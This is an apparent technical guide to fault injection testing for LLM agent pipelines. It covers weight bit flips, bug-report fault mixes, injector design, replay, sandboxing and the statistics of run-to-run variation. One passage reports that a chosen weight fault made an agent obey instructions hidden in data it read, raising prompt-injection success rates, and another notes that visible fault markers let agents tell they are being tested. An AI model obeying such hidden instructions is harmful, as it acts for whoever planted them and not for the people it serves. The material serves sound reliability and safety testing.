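A flip in a word of prose usually does less harm. Message 1 reads "Refund order 1182 if the goods came back undamaged". One flip can change "goods" into "gkods", but a model can often work out the intended word from context. If a flip turns the field name in message 4 into `amoent`, a conventional program that looks for `amount` won't find it, but a model may well still recognize the field.

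Numbers lack this protection, even in the middle of a sentence. One flip turns order 1182 into order 1183, and nothing else in message 1 shows which order the planner meant. Flipping bits at random in long messages will therefore use up many runs on harmless misspellings and errors that a parser rejects, which is another reason to edit numbers, dates and identifiers directly.

### Flips inside the model

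Hardware faults can also corrupt the model itself by changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, which are stored in the memory of the processors that run it. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested how changing a single weight affects an agent. In each faulted run, they chose a weight at random and flipped two of its bits rather than one, because the error correction in modern graphics processors repairs single flips. The weight stayed damaged for the whole run, while the tools and the runtime worked normally. They made 6,814 runs, more than 4,300 of them with a fault, on 218 tasks from three benchmarks.

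Message checksums cannot detect this corruption, which reaches the other components in one of three forms. The agent may send a malformed tool call, repeat one fragment of text until it reaches its output limit (a "token storm"), or take an action that is fluent and valid but wrong.

Rubey and colleagues give rates for the first two on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools over several turns. Recovery means the agent still completed the user's task correctly.

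| Model | Runs with a token storm | Recovered | Runs with a malformed call | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

The study reports its percentages for malformed calls inconsistently. Its table gives them as shares of runs, as does the table here, but its text describes the same percentages as shares of all tool calls. The 61.4% rate is also hard to interpret without the same model's rate in clean runs, because a model can write malformed calls even when its weights are intact.

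Some agents recovered from malformed calls by noticing that the requested change had not happened and issuing a corrected call. Others compared their call with the tool's required format and rewrote it. The zero for token storms is partly due to the benchmark, which ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. A runtime that cut off the output and sent the request to an undamaged copy of the model might do better.

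Runaway output also costs money. On HomeBench, a benchmark of smart-home commands, faults lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but raised its average output by 51.3%. Across the three benchmarks, runs with token storms accounted for 96.0% of the extra output. A shop that monitored only completed refunds could miss the fault until it received a higher bill.

The most worrying outcomes are fluent wrong actions, such as misreading a number, making an unjustified change to a transaction or escalating to the wrong recipient. Rubey and colleagues leave open how common these actions are. They followed up one flip that had made an agent obey instructions hidden in the data it was reading. When they ran all of AgentDojo with that flip in place, such attacks succeeded 43.0% of the time, against 31.0% without it, while the agent's performance on ordinary tasks was about the same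 (58.0% with the flip, 56.0% without). This flip was hand-picked. Averaged over many random faults, the rate of successful attacks barely changed.

A message injector can reproduce all three forms without touching any weights, but to be realistic it has to keep injecting them. A damaged weight affects every call until someone reloads the model, so the fault is permanent until then, even if its effects show up only now and then. It can also affect several agents at once. If the shop's worker and verifier use the same copy of the model, both are damaged, and a test that corrupts only the worker's message leaves out the damage to the verifier.

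### A mix drawn from bug reports

Once the individual faults are realistic, the tester has to decide how often to inject each one. Testers have traditionally copied the proportions in records of past failures. Natella's thesis describes an early example based on 408 software faults recorded in IBM's operating system MVS. In 38.0% of them, the immediate effect was a single wrong piece of data, such as a value or a flag, and in 16.9% several things went wrong at once. The rest involved wrong memory addresses or errors of control. The experimenters sampled their injected errors in the same proportions. This procedure requires years of failure records, which the operators of a new system do not have.

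Bug reports are a substitute. *iBiR* (2020) presents a tool that uses them to inject a small number of realistic bugs into the feature that users complained about. Iannillo and colleagues used bug reports on a larger scale to find out how the tools that agents call over MCP go wrong.

They collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers in September 2025 and took up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each, along with the discussion. Removing duplicates, build problems and text in other languages left 57,240 threads. GPT-4o then labelled each thread by the kind of failure it described and by its persistence. To check the labels, two researchers annotated a sample of 117 threads by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for the kind of failure and 0.80 for persistence.

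Most of the threads (42,411) described no failure. Iannillo and colleagues set aside the unclear cases, and the remaining 13,824 failures make up the mix.

| What the agent would receive | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error message | 9,841 | 71.2% |
| A well-formed result with wrong content | 1,889 | 13.7% |
| A result of the wrong type or structure | 559 | 4.0% |
| A result with a minor mistake | 192 | 1.4% |
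| No reply at all | 1,134 | 8.2% |
| A late reply | 209 | 1.5% |

Iannillo and colleagues group the three kinds of wrong result as silent content faults, which make up 19.1% of the failures, and the last two rows as timing faults, at 9.7%. The results with the wrong type or structure are not entirely silent, since a program that checks the format would notice them. Without these, about 15% of the failures were plausible faults. As for persistence, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient.

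This is the most systematic mix available for tool calls, but it covers only messages between agents and tools, not handoffs such as message 4. It also omits truncated replies and changes of format over time, both of which occur in practice. Even when the proportions are realistic, the individual faults may not be. To imitate a wrong result, the injector that uses this profile replaces about a third of the words in the tool's reply with random values of the same type, whereas a real bug that fetched the wrong order would return a coherent record.

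### Why reports are not operating rates

Explicit errors make up 71.2% of reported failures, which may differ from their share of all the failures an agent meets. The figure also doesn't show how many calls fail. For a failure to be reported, someone must notice it, think it worth reporting and be able to describe it. People report a tool that fails every time, but probably not a timeout that goes away on the second attempt, which may largely explain why transient faults are so rare in the table's source. One thread may also represent a single bad call or a hundred thousand.

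Silent faults are probably the most under-reported, because users cannot report what they do not notice. Suppose, for illustration, that users report one in 100 explicit errors and one in 1,000 silent wrong results. Then 712 reported explicit errors would correspond to 71,200 in use, and 191 reported silent faults would correspond to 191,000, so silent faults would outnumber explicit errors by nearly three to one.

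Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and therefore call their mix a stress profile. They cite some outside support from data on 520 software faults from 18 space missions, 61.4% of which recurred reliably under the same conditions. That is also a majority, but well below 91.3%, and a bug that recurs under the same conditions is not quite the same as a tool that fails on every call.

The proportions can also shift during the test. Iannillo and colleagues' injector picks a fault at a run's first tool call and, if the fault is permanent, applies it to every later call. Agents tended to give up early after receiving an error but kept calling tools after receiving wrong content without warning. As a result, permanent wrong results made up 12.5% of the specified mix but 28.9% of the faults that occurred. Intermittent faults fell from 8.0% to 0.3%. A tester should therefore state whether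 a mix refers to runs or to individual faults, and report both.

### When a stress mix serves better

A realistic mix is the right choice when the shop wants to predict how often refunds will go wrong, or to choose between two pipelines that handle different faults well. It is an inefficient way to find weak spots. In 200 runs with the mined proportions, about three would involve a late reply and one or two a transient fault of any kind, too few to learn anything about either. Iannillo and colleagues could draw no conclusions about transient or intermittent faults because these made up only 9 of the 1,905 faults they injected.

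A tester looking for weak spots does better to give each fault class the same number of runs, with extra runs for rare faults that do serious damage, such as a repeated payment call. This also keeps the realistic estimate within reach. If *f* is the share of runs that fail under a given class of fault and *w* is that class's share of faults in use, then

overall failure rate, given a fault = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ.

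The tester measures each *f* from the runs, and can add or change the weights later without running anything again. Suppose the refund pipeline fails in 10% of runs with an explicit error, 60% with a silent content fault and 30% with a timing fault. Under the mined mix, the overall failure rate is 0.712 × 10% + 0.191 × 60% + 0.097 × 30%, or about 21%. If the true mix is 25% explicit errors, 65% silent faults and 10% timing faults, the rate is about 45%. A single figure for the pipeline's robustness therefore means little unless the report also states the mix.

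The shop can eventually measure its own weights. Its logs already record the total number of tool calls and how many end in an error or a timeout. Silent faults leave no such entry, so someone has to compare the amounts in a random sample of completed refunds with the order records. If an audit of 1,000 refunds finds two wrong amounts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%. Until the shop has audited many more refunds, it is safer to calculate the overall rate for several mixes and check whether the decision depends on which mix is right.

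## Building the injector and checking that it works

Once the tester has chosen the faults, a program called the injector introduces them. It sits on the path between a sender and a receiver, so it can change or withhold a message without modifying the agents' code. The place where it acts is the *injection point*. Zhou and colleagues put their injection point after the sender produces a message and before the receiver uses it.

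### Four steps for each message

MCP-Injector, the tool Iannillo and colleagues built for their experiments, observes each tool call, decides whether to inject a fault, acts on that decision, and records what it did. The same four steps work for any message in the refund pipeline.

```
on_send(m):
    n = count_so_far(m.sender, m.receiver) + 1    # observe
    op = do_nothing                               # decide
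    if rule.matches(m, n): op = rule.operator
    deliveries = op(m)                            # act
    for (copy, delay) in deliveries:
        deliver_later(copy, delay)
    log(run, n, op.name, m, deliveries)           # record

on_receive(copy):
    log(run, "received", copy)
```

Each operator returns a list of deliveries. The do-nothing operator returns one unchanged copy with no delay. A loss returns an empty list, a duplication returns two copies, and a content fault returns one copy with different text. Reordering takes a little more code, because the injector must hold one message until a later one has passed. A tool call and its reply count as two messages, so the tester can drop either one.

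The following rule multiplies the amount in message 4 by ten, once:

```yaml
rule: amount-times-ten
from: worker
to: verifier
occurrence: 1           # the first such message in the run
operator: multiply
field: payload.amount
factor: 10
persistence: transient  # once, then stop
```

The worker sends `{"amount": 250}` and the verifier receives `{"amount": 2500}`, along with an order record that still shows 250. If the verifier objects and the worker resends the amount, the second message arrives intact.

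### Where to put the injector

Existing tools intercept messages in three places. One is the tool-call path, where MCP-Injector acts as the tool server to the agent and as a client to the real server. Iannillo's *ChaosLLM* describes an earlier tool that wraps the line of code where the agent framework LangChain calls a tool.

Zhou and colleagues' interceptor and llmmas-otel can both inject faults into messages between agents. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) built llmmas-otel on the tracing standard OpenTelemetry and describe it in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. To use it, developers mark the relevant points in their workflow, then write rules that select messages by sender, receiver, phase of work or channel. The tool can also inject faults into tool and model calls.

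AgentChaos injects faults at the third place, the connection to the model provider. It intercepts the HTTP responses that carry the model's output, so it works with any agent framework that calls its model through the usual interface.

| Injection point | Faults the tools can express | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (MCP-Injector, ChaosLLM) | Errors, delays, hangs, wrong results | Handoffs between agents (messages 1, 4 and 5); duplicates |
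| Agent messages (llmmas-otel) | Delay, loss, truncation | Wrong values and duplicates, unless the tester adds an operator |
| Agent messages (Zhou and colleagues) | Loss, delay, duplication, stale replay, wrong task, altered content | Faults in traffic with the model provider |
| Model responses (AgentChaos) | Server errors, timeouts, empty, truncated or garbled output, wrong format, wrong tool arguments | Faults that arise after the model has answered, such as a handoff lost on the way |

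The same wrong number can represent different faults depending on where the injector introduces it. Changing the worker's model response to 2500 simulates a model error. The runtime will normally save that response in the worker's history, so the worker will repeat 2500 to any agent that asks. Changing message 4 instead simulates corruption in transit. The worker's history still contains 250, so a verifier that asks for confirmation will get the right answer.

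For a payment, it also matters whether the fault occurs before or after the tool has acted. MCP-Injector produces its errors and silent drops without contacting the real tool, so they cannot reproduce the double payment described earlier, in which the decision agent retries after the service has already paid. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tests a crash before an action takes effect and a response lost afterwards as separate faults. The decision agent receives no answer in either case, but it needs to retry only in the first. To test both, the shop's injector must be able either to drop the payment request or to forward it and drop the reply.

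### Operators and schedules in MCP-Injector

MCP-Injector has six fault operators and one that does nothing.

| Operator | What happens to the tool call |
|---|---|
| OP0, null | The reply passes unchanged |
| OP1, minor mistake | About 8% of the words in the reply change slightly |
| OP2, incorrect output | Random values of the same type replace about 35% of the words |
| OP3, invalid output | The reply has the wrong data type |
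| OP4, explicit error | An error message takes the place of the reply |
| OP5, delayed response | The reply arrives 30 seconds late |
| OP6, silent drop | No reply ever comes |

Iannillo and colleagues chose the settings to keep the operators distinct. A healthy tool responds within a few seconds and the connection times out after 60, so a 30-second delay is disruptive but does not cause a timeout. They kept OP2 well below 100% because completely garbled replies usually fail to parse, which would make OP2 the same as OP3.

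A schedule controls how long each fault persists. MCP-Injector samples each fault's operator and persistence together from the mined mix in the previous section. In ChaosLLM, every fault lasts for the whole run, so its tests cannot show whether a retry would have worked.

The intermittent schedule went wrong in a way that other testers could easily repeat. Iannillo and colleagues designed it to alternate between faulty and correct phases. On each call, a correct phase turns faulty with probability *a*, and a faulty phase ends with probability *d*. In the long run, the share of faulty calls is

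*a* / (*a* + *d*).

They set *d* to 0.3 and chose *a* so that this share matched the bug reports. For explicit errors, the reports contained 669 intermittent cases and 9,075 permanent ones, which gives *a* = 0.3 × 669 / 9,075, or about 0.022, and a faulty share of 6.9%.

The program they shipped uses *a* differently. While an intermittent fault is in force, which is about 4.3 calls on average, each call fails independently with probability *a*. For an explicit error, *a* is 0.022, so an intermittent one fires an average of about 0.1 times per draw (0.022 × 4.3). The median run made two tool calls, which gives such a fault about a 4% chance of firing at all. This explains why intermittent faults almost disappeared from the experiment, as the previous section noted.

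The intended formula is also doubtful, because the share of bug reports that describe intermittent faults doesn't measure how often a given intermittent fault occurs. For example, a connection could fail on every second call even if few bug reports describe such faults. The weights in the draw already make intermittent faults rare, and using the same ratio in the schedule reduces their frequency again.

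A quick precaution is to run the schedule on several thousand made-up calls, without a model, and count how often each fault fires. AgentChaos's schedules are simpler and easier to check this way. Its intermittent faults hit each call with a probability of 30%, and its "burst" hits the first three calls and then stops, as a rate limit might.

### Replaying recorded responses

Two runs of the refund pipeline can differ because the order database changed between them, regardless of the injected fault. Record and replay removes this source of variation. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) starts with a clean run against the real tools and saves every tool response under the tool's name, the arguments and the position of the call. In the faulted run, it answers matching calls from these saved responses and changes exactly one of them. Any call without a match goes to the real tool.

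Suppose AgentCheck changes the price in the order record to 2,500 dollars. If the worker accepts the price, the remaining calls may still match the recording. If it checks the price by looking up the customer's payment history, that call goes live because it wasn't part of the clean run. The worker can then find the correct amount, which a fixed list of responses would not allow. But the live data may be newer than the recorded data, and the two may differ for reasons unrelated to the fault.

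Other replay tools stop when a call doesn't match the recording. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) replay model and tool responses up to a chosen point, check the position and content of every request against the recording, and stop at the first mismatch. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) checks only how often the run reaches each recorded step, so an extra lookup stops the replay but a change of order does not. Stopping suits a test that needs an identical history up to the fault. After the fault, the agent must be free to behave differently, so live calls or a simulated environment work better.

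Replaying a part's saved output also cannot test that part. AgentCheck replays tool responses and runs the model live, which shows how the model reacts to a fault. Xu instead reused 96 saved model responses across several versions of the surrounding software. This shows how the software handles an interrupted action, but not how a model would respond to it.

AgentCheck does not hold the model's own choices fixed, so a difference between two runs can come from the model as well as from the injected fault. Mazumder and Lia attribute such differences to the fault because they reran 36 of their 120 scenarios with the same saved responses and got the same pass or fail verdicts, but this conclusion is too strong for longer tasks. Luan and colleagues studied 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems with the model at temperature 0, which is supposed to make it always choose its most likely next word.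 Rerunning a task from the start reproduced the original failure 67.97% of the time. Replaying the history up to a chosen point and continuing live from there raised this only to 80.78%. A tester who uses replay therefore still needs repeated runs, both with and without the fault.

### A control that does nothing

Clean runs should pass through the injector with the do-nothing operator in place, so that comparing them with the faulted runs shows the effect of the fault rather than of the injector. Ideally, the tester also makes some runs with no injector and compares them with the do-nothing runs to check whether the injector itself affects the pipeline.

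Iannillo and colleagues ran all three conditions on six combinations of model and agent framework. They compared three quality scores with and without the injector, and none of the 18 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This does not prove that the injector had no effect, and they do not rule out a slight one in one combination, where all three scores were lower with the injector, by 0.27 to 0.45 points out of 10. Such an effect would be small compared with that of the faults, which lowered the average task score by 4.85 points. The injector also added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to each tool call, which is short compared with the model's response time.

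Controls are especially important for small faults. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Runs took 59.2 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs account for much of the average increase. A ChatDev run contains many model calls of varying length, so the delay may not have caused all of the extra time.

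### Proof that the fault arrived

A scheduled fault may never reach its target, because the pipeline may stop early or the agent may never send the message that triggers the rule. An *applied fault* is one that reached its target. Only runs with an applied fault can be used to judge how the pipeline handles faults.

ChaosLLM's results show how misleading it can be to count runs in which the agent never calls the hanging tool. Iannillo gave agents five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and made a tool hang for the whole run. The agents answered correctly in 15 of 45 runs, but in all 15 the agent had worked out the answer itself without calling the hanging tool. The 33% success rate is therefore not a measure of fault tolerance, since no agent called the hanging tool and then recovered.

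Zhou and colleagues check that each fault was applied by comparing the message sent with the one that arrived, or by examining the delivery record if the fault involves timing or loss. Of 16,200 scheduled faults, 318 never reached their target, and the researchers excluded those runs from their analysis of the faults' effects. In the pseudocode above, the second log entry is used for this check. A message is confirmed lost if the log has a "sent" entry with an empty list of deliveries and no "received" entry.

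The log should also show that the fault changed something. For example, multiplying an amount of zero by ten leaves it at zero, but the injector will still record that it fired. Zhang and colleagues automatically checked for the trace each fault should leave, such as at least three identical tool calls for a loop. When a trace was missing, they repaired the injector instead of dropping the case.

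A trial is best labeled "unknown" if there is no proof that the fault occurred. In Xu's first experiment, 500 trials on each of two operating systems were supposed to lose or delay a response after the action had taken effect, but the injector kept no receipts to confirm that this had happened. Xu counted all of these trials as unknown and ran a separate set with receipts, which confirmed the fault in all 500 trials on Linux. On Windows, one trial timed out before it began, and Xu recorded that result as missing.

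### Hiding the fault log and resetting the environment

The agents must not be able to read the injector's log. An agent that sees a "fault injected" note can discount the message for a reason it would never have in real use. Zhang and colleagues keep the log in a separate file and remove all markers from the records they use for diagnosis. MCP-Injector instead adds a header to altered responses so logging software can recognise them, and llmmas-otel marks the fault in the trace. These markers are safe only if the runtime does not pass them to a model.

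The wording of an error can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. In five ChaosLLM runs, gpt-4-mini copied the raw text of an injected exception into its answer, which shows that the text reaches the model. An injected timeout should therefore have the same wording as a real one.

Each run also needs to start from the same state. If one run refunds order 1182 and the next uses the same database, the order is already marked as refunded. The payment service may then reject the second refund, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the pipeline caught the injected fault. The tester also needs to reset the agents' memories, message queues and saved files. ChaosLLM starts a new process for each run, which clears the program's memory but would not undo a change in an external database.

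### What a seed fixes

Fixing the random seed makes the injector draw the same random numbers in every run, but the agents can still send different messages. Suppose a rule drops 30% of database lookups, and a certain seed lets the first lookup through and drops the second. If the worker looks up an order twice, the second lookup fails. If it looks up the order only once in the next run, no fault occurs.

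If an injector takes its random numbers from a single stream, one extra call early in the run shifts all later draws. The tester can avoid this by computing each draw from the seed, the sender, the receiver and the message's position among those sent from that sender to that receiver. An extra call elsewhere in the pipeline then doesn't change whether a given message is altered.

Even sending a seed to the model does not guarantee that a remote service or local program will repeat a run exactly. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which sets out a replay procedure for agents that use tools, treats the seed as useful information about a run but not as such a guarantee. It recommends recording both the settings the tester requested and those actually sent to the model provider.

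### Payments belong in a sandbox

Both fault tests and clean runs of the refund pipeline can move real money. AgentCheck's recording run makes real tool calls, so Mazumder and Lia intend it for tools that only read data or that run in a sandbox, an isolated copy where actions have no outside effect. Replay offers no protection once the pipeline makes live calls. A recording contains a tool's inputs and outputs, but not the changes the tool made elsewhere.

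The shop therefore needs a stand-in for the payment service that keeps its own record of every payment. Xu used a small database for this and kept its record separate from the agent software's log. The two must be separate because the faults can make the pipeline's log wrong. If the decision agent reports one refund but the payment record contains two, the customer would have received 500 dollars.

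The stand-in must also follow the real service's rules. If the real service rejects a refund number it has already seen and the stand-in does not, the test will report double payments that could never happen. The test will miss possible double payments if only the stand-in rejects repeats.

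## Telling a fault's effect from chance variation

Suppose the shop multiplies the amount in message 4 by ten in 200 runs, and the pipeline still pays the right refund in 150 of them. In 200 clean runs, it pays the right refund in 160. The fault may have caused the difference, or the difference may be due to chance. Even if the fault had no effect, the two counts would differ by at least ten in roughly one test in four.

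### When two clean runs differ

Classical fault injection avoids the problem of chance variation by comparing each faulted run with a fault-free "golden run". The tester often records a trace of each run, such as every instruction and the value it produced, then compares the two traces line by line and counts any difference as an effect of the fault.

Golden-run comparison was unreliable for programs with several threads (parts that run at the same time) long before LLM agents. *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (Winter, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of four threads that add work items to a shared queue. One clean run may leave the queue as 0, 1, 2, 3 and the next as 3, 2, 1, 0. The order doesn't affect the program, but a golden-run comparison reports an error. An earlier study of five such programs, *IPA* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2017), found that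 on average about 10% of the trace differed between clean runs on the same input.

They replaced the exact trace with *likely invariants*, properties that held in every clean run they observed. In a program that prices stock options, for example, one function always left its input unchanged. A faulted run that changes the input violates this invariant, whatever order the threads ran in. The set of invariants stopped changing within ten clean runs. But the share of faults that violated at least one invariant ranged from 10% to 97%, depending on the program and the type of fault, so a faulted run with no violations is weak evidence that the fault had no effect.

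Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2020), in *Fault Injection Analytics*, applied a similar idea to messages between the parts of OpenStack, a cloud computing platform. They recorded several fault-free runs and used them to train a model of which messages normally follow which. In a faulted run, they flagged only the differences that were improbable under the model. This halved the false alarms caused by ordinary variation.

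Invariants also work for the refund pipeline. In a correct run, the payment service receives one payment call per refund, the call follows the verifier's approval, and the amount matches the order record. The wording of the evidence can vary without breaking these invariants.

Chan and colleagues could compare a program's final output with that of a clean run, because only the steps leading to it varied between runs. An agent pipeline's outcome also varies, even without a fault, so the tester has to compare how often clean and faulted runs fail.

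### How much agents vary without a fault

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in 60,000 runs of coding agents. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature on the same 500 tasks ten times. Depending on the combination, the share of tasks solved was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher in the best pass than in the worst. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread.

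Even at temperature 0, a model can respond differently to the same input, because the software that serves it can group requests and order its arithmetic differently each time. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model ranks first, and each later word depends on the earlier ones. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The "search" run looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the "check" run searched the whole directory and succeeded.

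Overall scores hide much of this variation, because tasks that switch from success to failure offset those that switch the other way. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that between two identical sets of runs at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched with one model and 104 of 820 (12.7%) with another. For a fault test that compares each task with and without the fault, this switching rate is more relevant than the change in overall score.

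Results probably vary more between runs when tasks are longer. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation in complex tasks that span several applications. An early difference has more chances to grow in such tasks, as it does in a pipeline of several agents.

A few repeats are not enough to tell a fault's effect from chance variation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on one task. Identical runs of a typical pairing varied more than the six pairings' averages did. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

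The software builds, server load and request routing behind a hosted model can change at any time. If a team makes its clean runs on Monday and its faulted runs on Friday, it may mistake a change in the model for an effect of the fault. Alternating clean and faulted runs reduces this risk.

### The loss that a harmless fault appears to cause

A tester may want to ignore tasks that the pipeline cannot do anyway. Zhou and colleagues do this with a measure they call *clean-conditional loss*. It is the share of tasks that fail with the fault among those that succeeded in the matching clean run:

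loss = (tasks that succeeded clean and failed faulted) / (tasks that succeeded clean).

A run counts only if the fault reached it. Even with a harmless fault, a loss of 20% can occur by chance, so a loss of that size doesn't necessarily mean that the fault broke a fifth of the tasks that the pipeline could do.

Suppose a fault has no effect, and the shop tests it on 200 refunds that each succeed 80% of the time. In the clean runs, about 160 refunds succeed. When the shop repeats those 160 with the fault, each again has an 80% chance of success, so about 32 fail and the measured loss is 20%. The measure leaves out the 40 or so refunds that failed in the clean runs, about 32 of which succeed when repeated with the fault. Across all 200 refunds, about 160 succeed with or without the fault.

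More generally, let pᵢ be the chance that task i succeeds without a fault. If two runs of the same task vary independently, a harmless fault has an expected loss of about

no-effect loss = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ pᵢ.

The result depends on how success is spread over the tasks, even when the average stays at 80%:

| Tasks | No-effect loss |
|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 20% |
| Half always succeed, half succeed 60% of the time | 15% |
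| 80% always succeed, 20% always fail | 0% |

In the second row, for instance, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is half of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.12, and dividing that by 0.8 gives 15%. The clean success rate therefore sets only an upper limit on the no-effect loss, and one clean run per task is not enough to determine the true value.

A second set of clean runs can correct for this. The tester takes the tasks that succeeded in the first clean set and measures what share of them fail in the second. That share estimates the loss that would appear even if the fault had no effect. If 35% of the selected tasks fail with the fault and 20% fail in the second clean set, the fault accounts for about 15 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues ran every clean condition three times, so they could make this correction without new runs. It would matter little for their workflows with losses above 96%, but it could noticeably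 lower the smallest loss they report, 36.8%.

Some benchmarks already publish the figures needed to calculate the no-effect loss, which is the share of successful runs that would fail on a repeat even without a fault. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports how often an agent succeeds in one run and how often it succeeds in both of two runs. On travel bookings without injected faults, the figures were 87.5% and 75.0%, so the no-effect loss is 1 − 75.0/87.5, or about 14%. On simple scheduling tasks, every run succeeded, so the no-effect loss was zero. These estimates are rough because there were only two runs per configuration and five tasks in each domain.

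### The robustness score in MAS-FIRE

In MAS-FIRE, Jia and colleagues use a closely related measure, the *robustness score*, which is the number of tasks completed under a fault divided by the number completed without one. A high score is supposed to mean that the system tolerates the fault.

The definition is ambiguous because the text counts only tasks that the system originally solved, while the formula counts every task completed under the fault. Under the text's version, the score is one minus the clean-conditional loss, so a harmless fault can score well below 100%. Under the formula, a harmless fault scores about 100% on average and can exceed it by chance.

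Jia and colleagues ran each task once per condition, so they have no second clean run to correct the score for chance variation. This matters little for a system that nearly always succeeds, such as MetaGPT, which writes software and solved 99.0% of its tasks with GPT-5. A harmless fault there would score at least about 99% by either reading. The missing run matters much more for Camel, which shops on a simulated website and solved only 33.0% or 37.8% of its tasks, depending on the model.

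When the injected fault removed essential information, Camel scored about 67% and MetaGPT more than 90%. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to MetaGPT's shared message pool, where agents can look up lost information. The pool may well help, but single runs cannot separate its benefit from Camel's own inconsistency. For example, if 56% of Camel's tasks succeeded 67% of the time and the rest always failed, Camel would solve about 37.5% of its tasks without a fault. If the score is the share of those solved tasks that Camel solves again with the fault, a harmless fault would score 67%. Chance cannot explain the study's most extreme result, a score of 0% for MetaGPT when its agents had orders to trust one another blindly.

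### How many runs a test needs

The number of runs depends mainly on the size of the effect that the tester wants to detect. Two conventions set the standard of proof. At 5% significance, a harmless fault has a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect. At 80% power, a fault that really has the expected effect has an 80% chance of showing up. If p₁ and p₂ are the clean and faulted success rates and p̄ is their average, the number of independent runs in each arm (clean or faulted) is about

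n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a pipeline that succeeds in 80% of clean runs, this gives:

| Success rate with the fault | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1,094 |
| 70% | 294 |
| 65% | 138 |
| 60% | 82 |
| 50% | 39 |

The shop's 200 runs per arm were enough to reliably detect a fall to 65% but not one to 75%. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. A team looking for weak spots can therefore screen many faults with about 40 runs each, enough to find those that do severe damage, and save the large samples for the faults that matter most.

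A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that a fault is harmless. If the shop makes 138 runs per arm and 80% succeed in each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends from about −9 to +9 percentage points, so the fault could be spoiling one refund in 11.

Published sample sizes are easy to misread because "run" can mean one attempt at a task or one pass through a whole set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent can detect a two-point improvement in a typical case. Each of their runs covers all 500 tasks, so nine runs are 4,500 attempts per agent.

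### The same tasks in both arms

The table assumes that all runs are independent. A tester can often do better by running each task both with and without the fault and comparing the results task by task. If the two groups of runs use different tasks, one group may happen to get more of the difficult refunds.

The more the tasks' success rates differ, the more pairing reduces the number of runs needed to detect a small effect. If every refund succeeds 80% of the time, pairing doesn't reduce the number at all. If half the refunds always succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time, pairing reduces it by about a quarter. If 70% always succeed, 10% always fail and 20% succeed half the time, the reduction is about two thirds.

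When each task has one clean run and one faulted run, McNemar's test is a simple way to compare them. It uses only the tasks whose outcomes differ and checks whether more of them went from success to failure than from failure to success. If the fault is harmless, the two changes are equally likely, as in the earlier example, where 32 refunds were lost and 32 gained.

Running the same task many times is a poor substitute for more tasks. Ten runs of order 1182 reveal a lot about order 1182 but little about orders with vouchers or partial returns. Statisticians express this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. With m runs of each task, the effective number of independent runs is about

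total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

In the example where half the refunds always succeed and half succeed 60% of the time, ρ is 0.25. If the shop runs 20 refunds from this mix ten times each, the 200 runs estimate the overall refund success rate only about as precisely as 62 independent runs would. Pairing removes the differences in difficulty, but the fault may still affect some tasks more than others. If the fault breaks only refunds with vouchers, repeating the same voucher order does not show how common such orders are.

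The unit of analysis should therefore be the task. Zhou and colleagues draw tasks at random from their sample, with replacement, and keep all the runs of each task they draw. They repeat this 10,000 times, recalculating the result each time, and take the confidence interval from the spread of the results.

It also helps to recompute the average with each task left out in turn, because a single task can dominate it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one configuration that led another by 0.054 on average across a family of tasks, and by 0.300 on one of them. If the family had six tasks, that one would account for 0.050 of the lead.

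### Runs that meet many faults, and runs that meet none

The number of faults in a run often depends on what the agent does. Gupta's injector gives each tool call a separate chance of a fault. If that chance is one in five, a run with two calls has a 36% chance of at least one fault, and a run with five calls has a 67% chance. An agent that checks its work with extra calls therefore faces a harder test.

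The same thing happened in the MCP-Injector study, where Iannillo and colleagues found an average of 8.6 faults per run with one agent framework and 2.3 and 1.8 with the other two. They therefore treat the differences in robustness between frameworks as suggestive. To compare how well agents handle a fault, a tester can inject it once, into a message that every agent has to send. A fixed fault rate per call is better for testing how each agent would do on an unreliable connection, where more calls do mean more faults.

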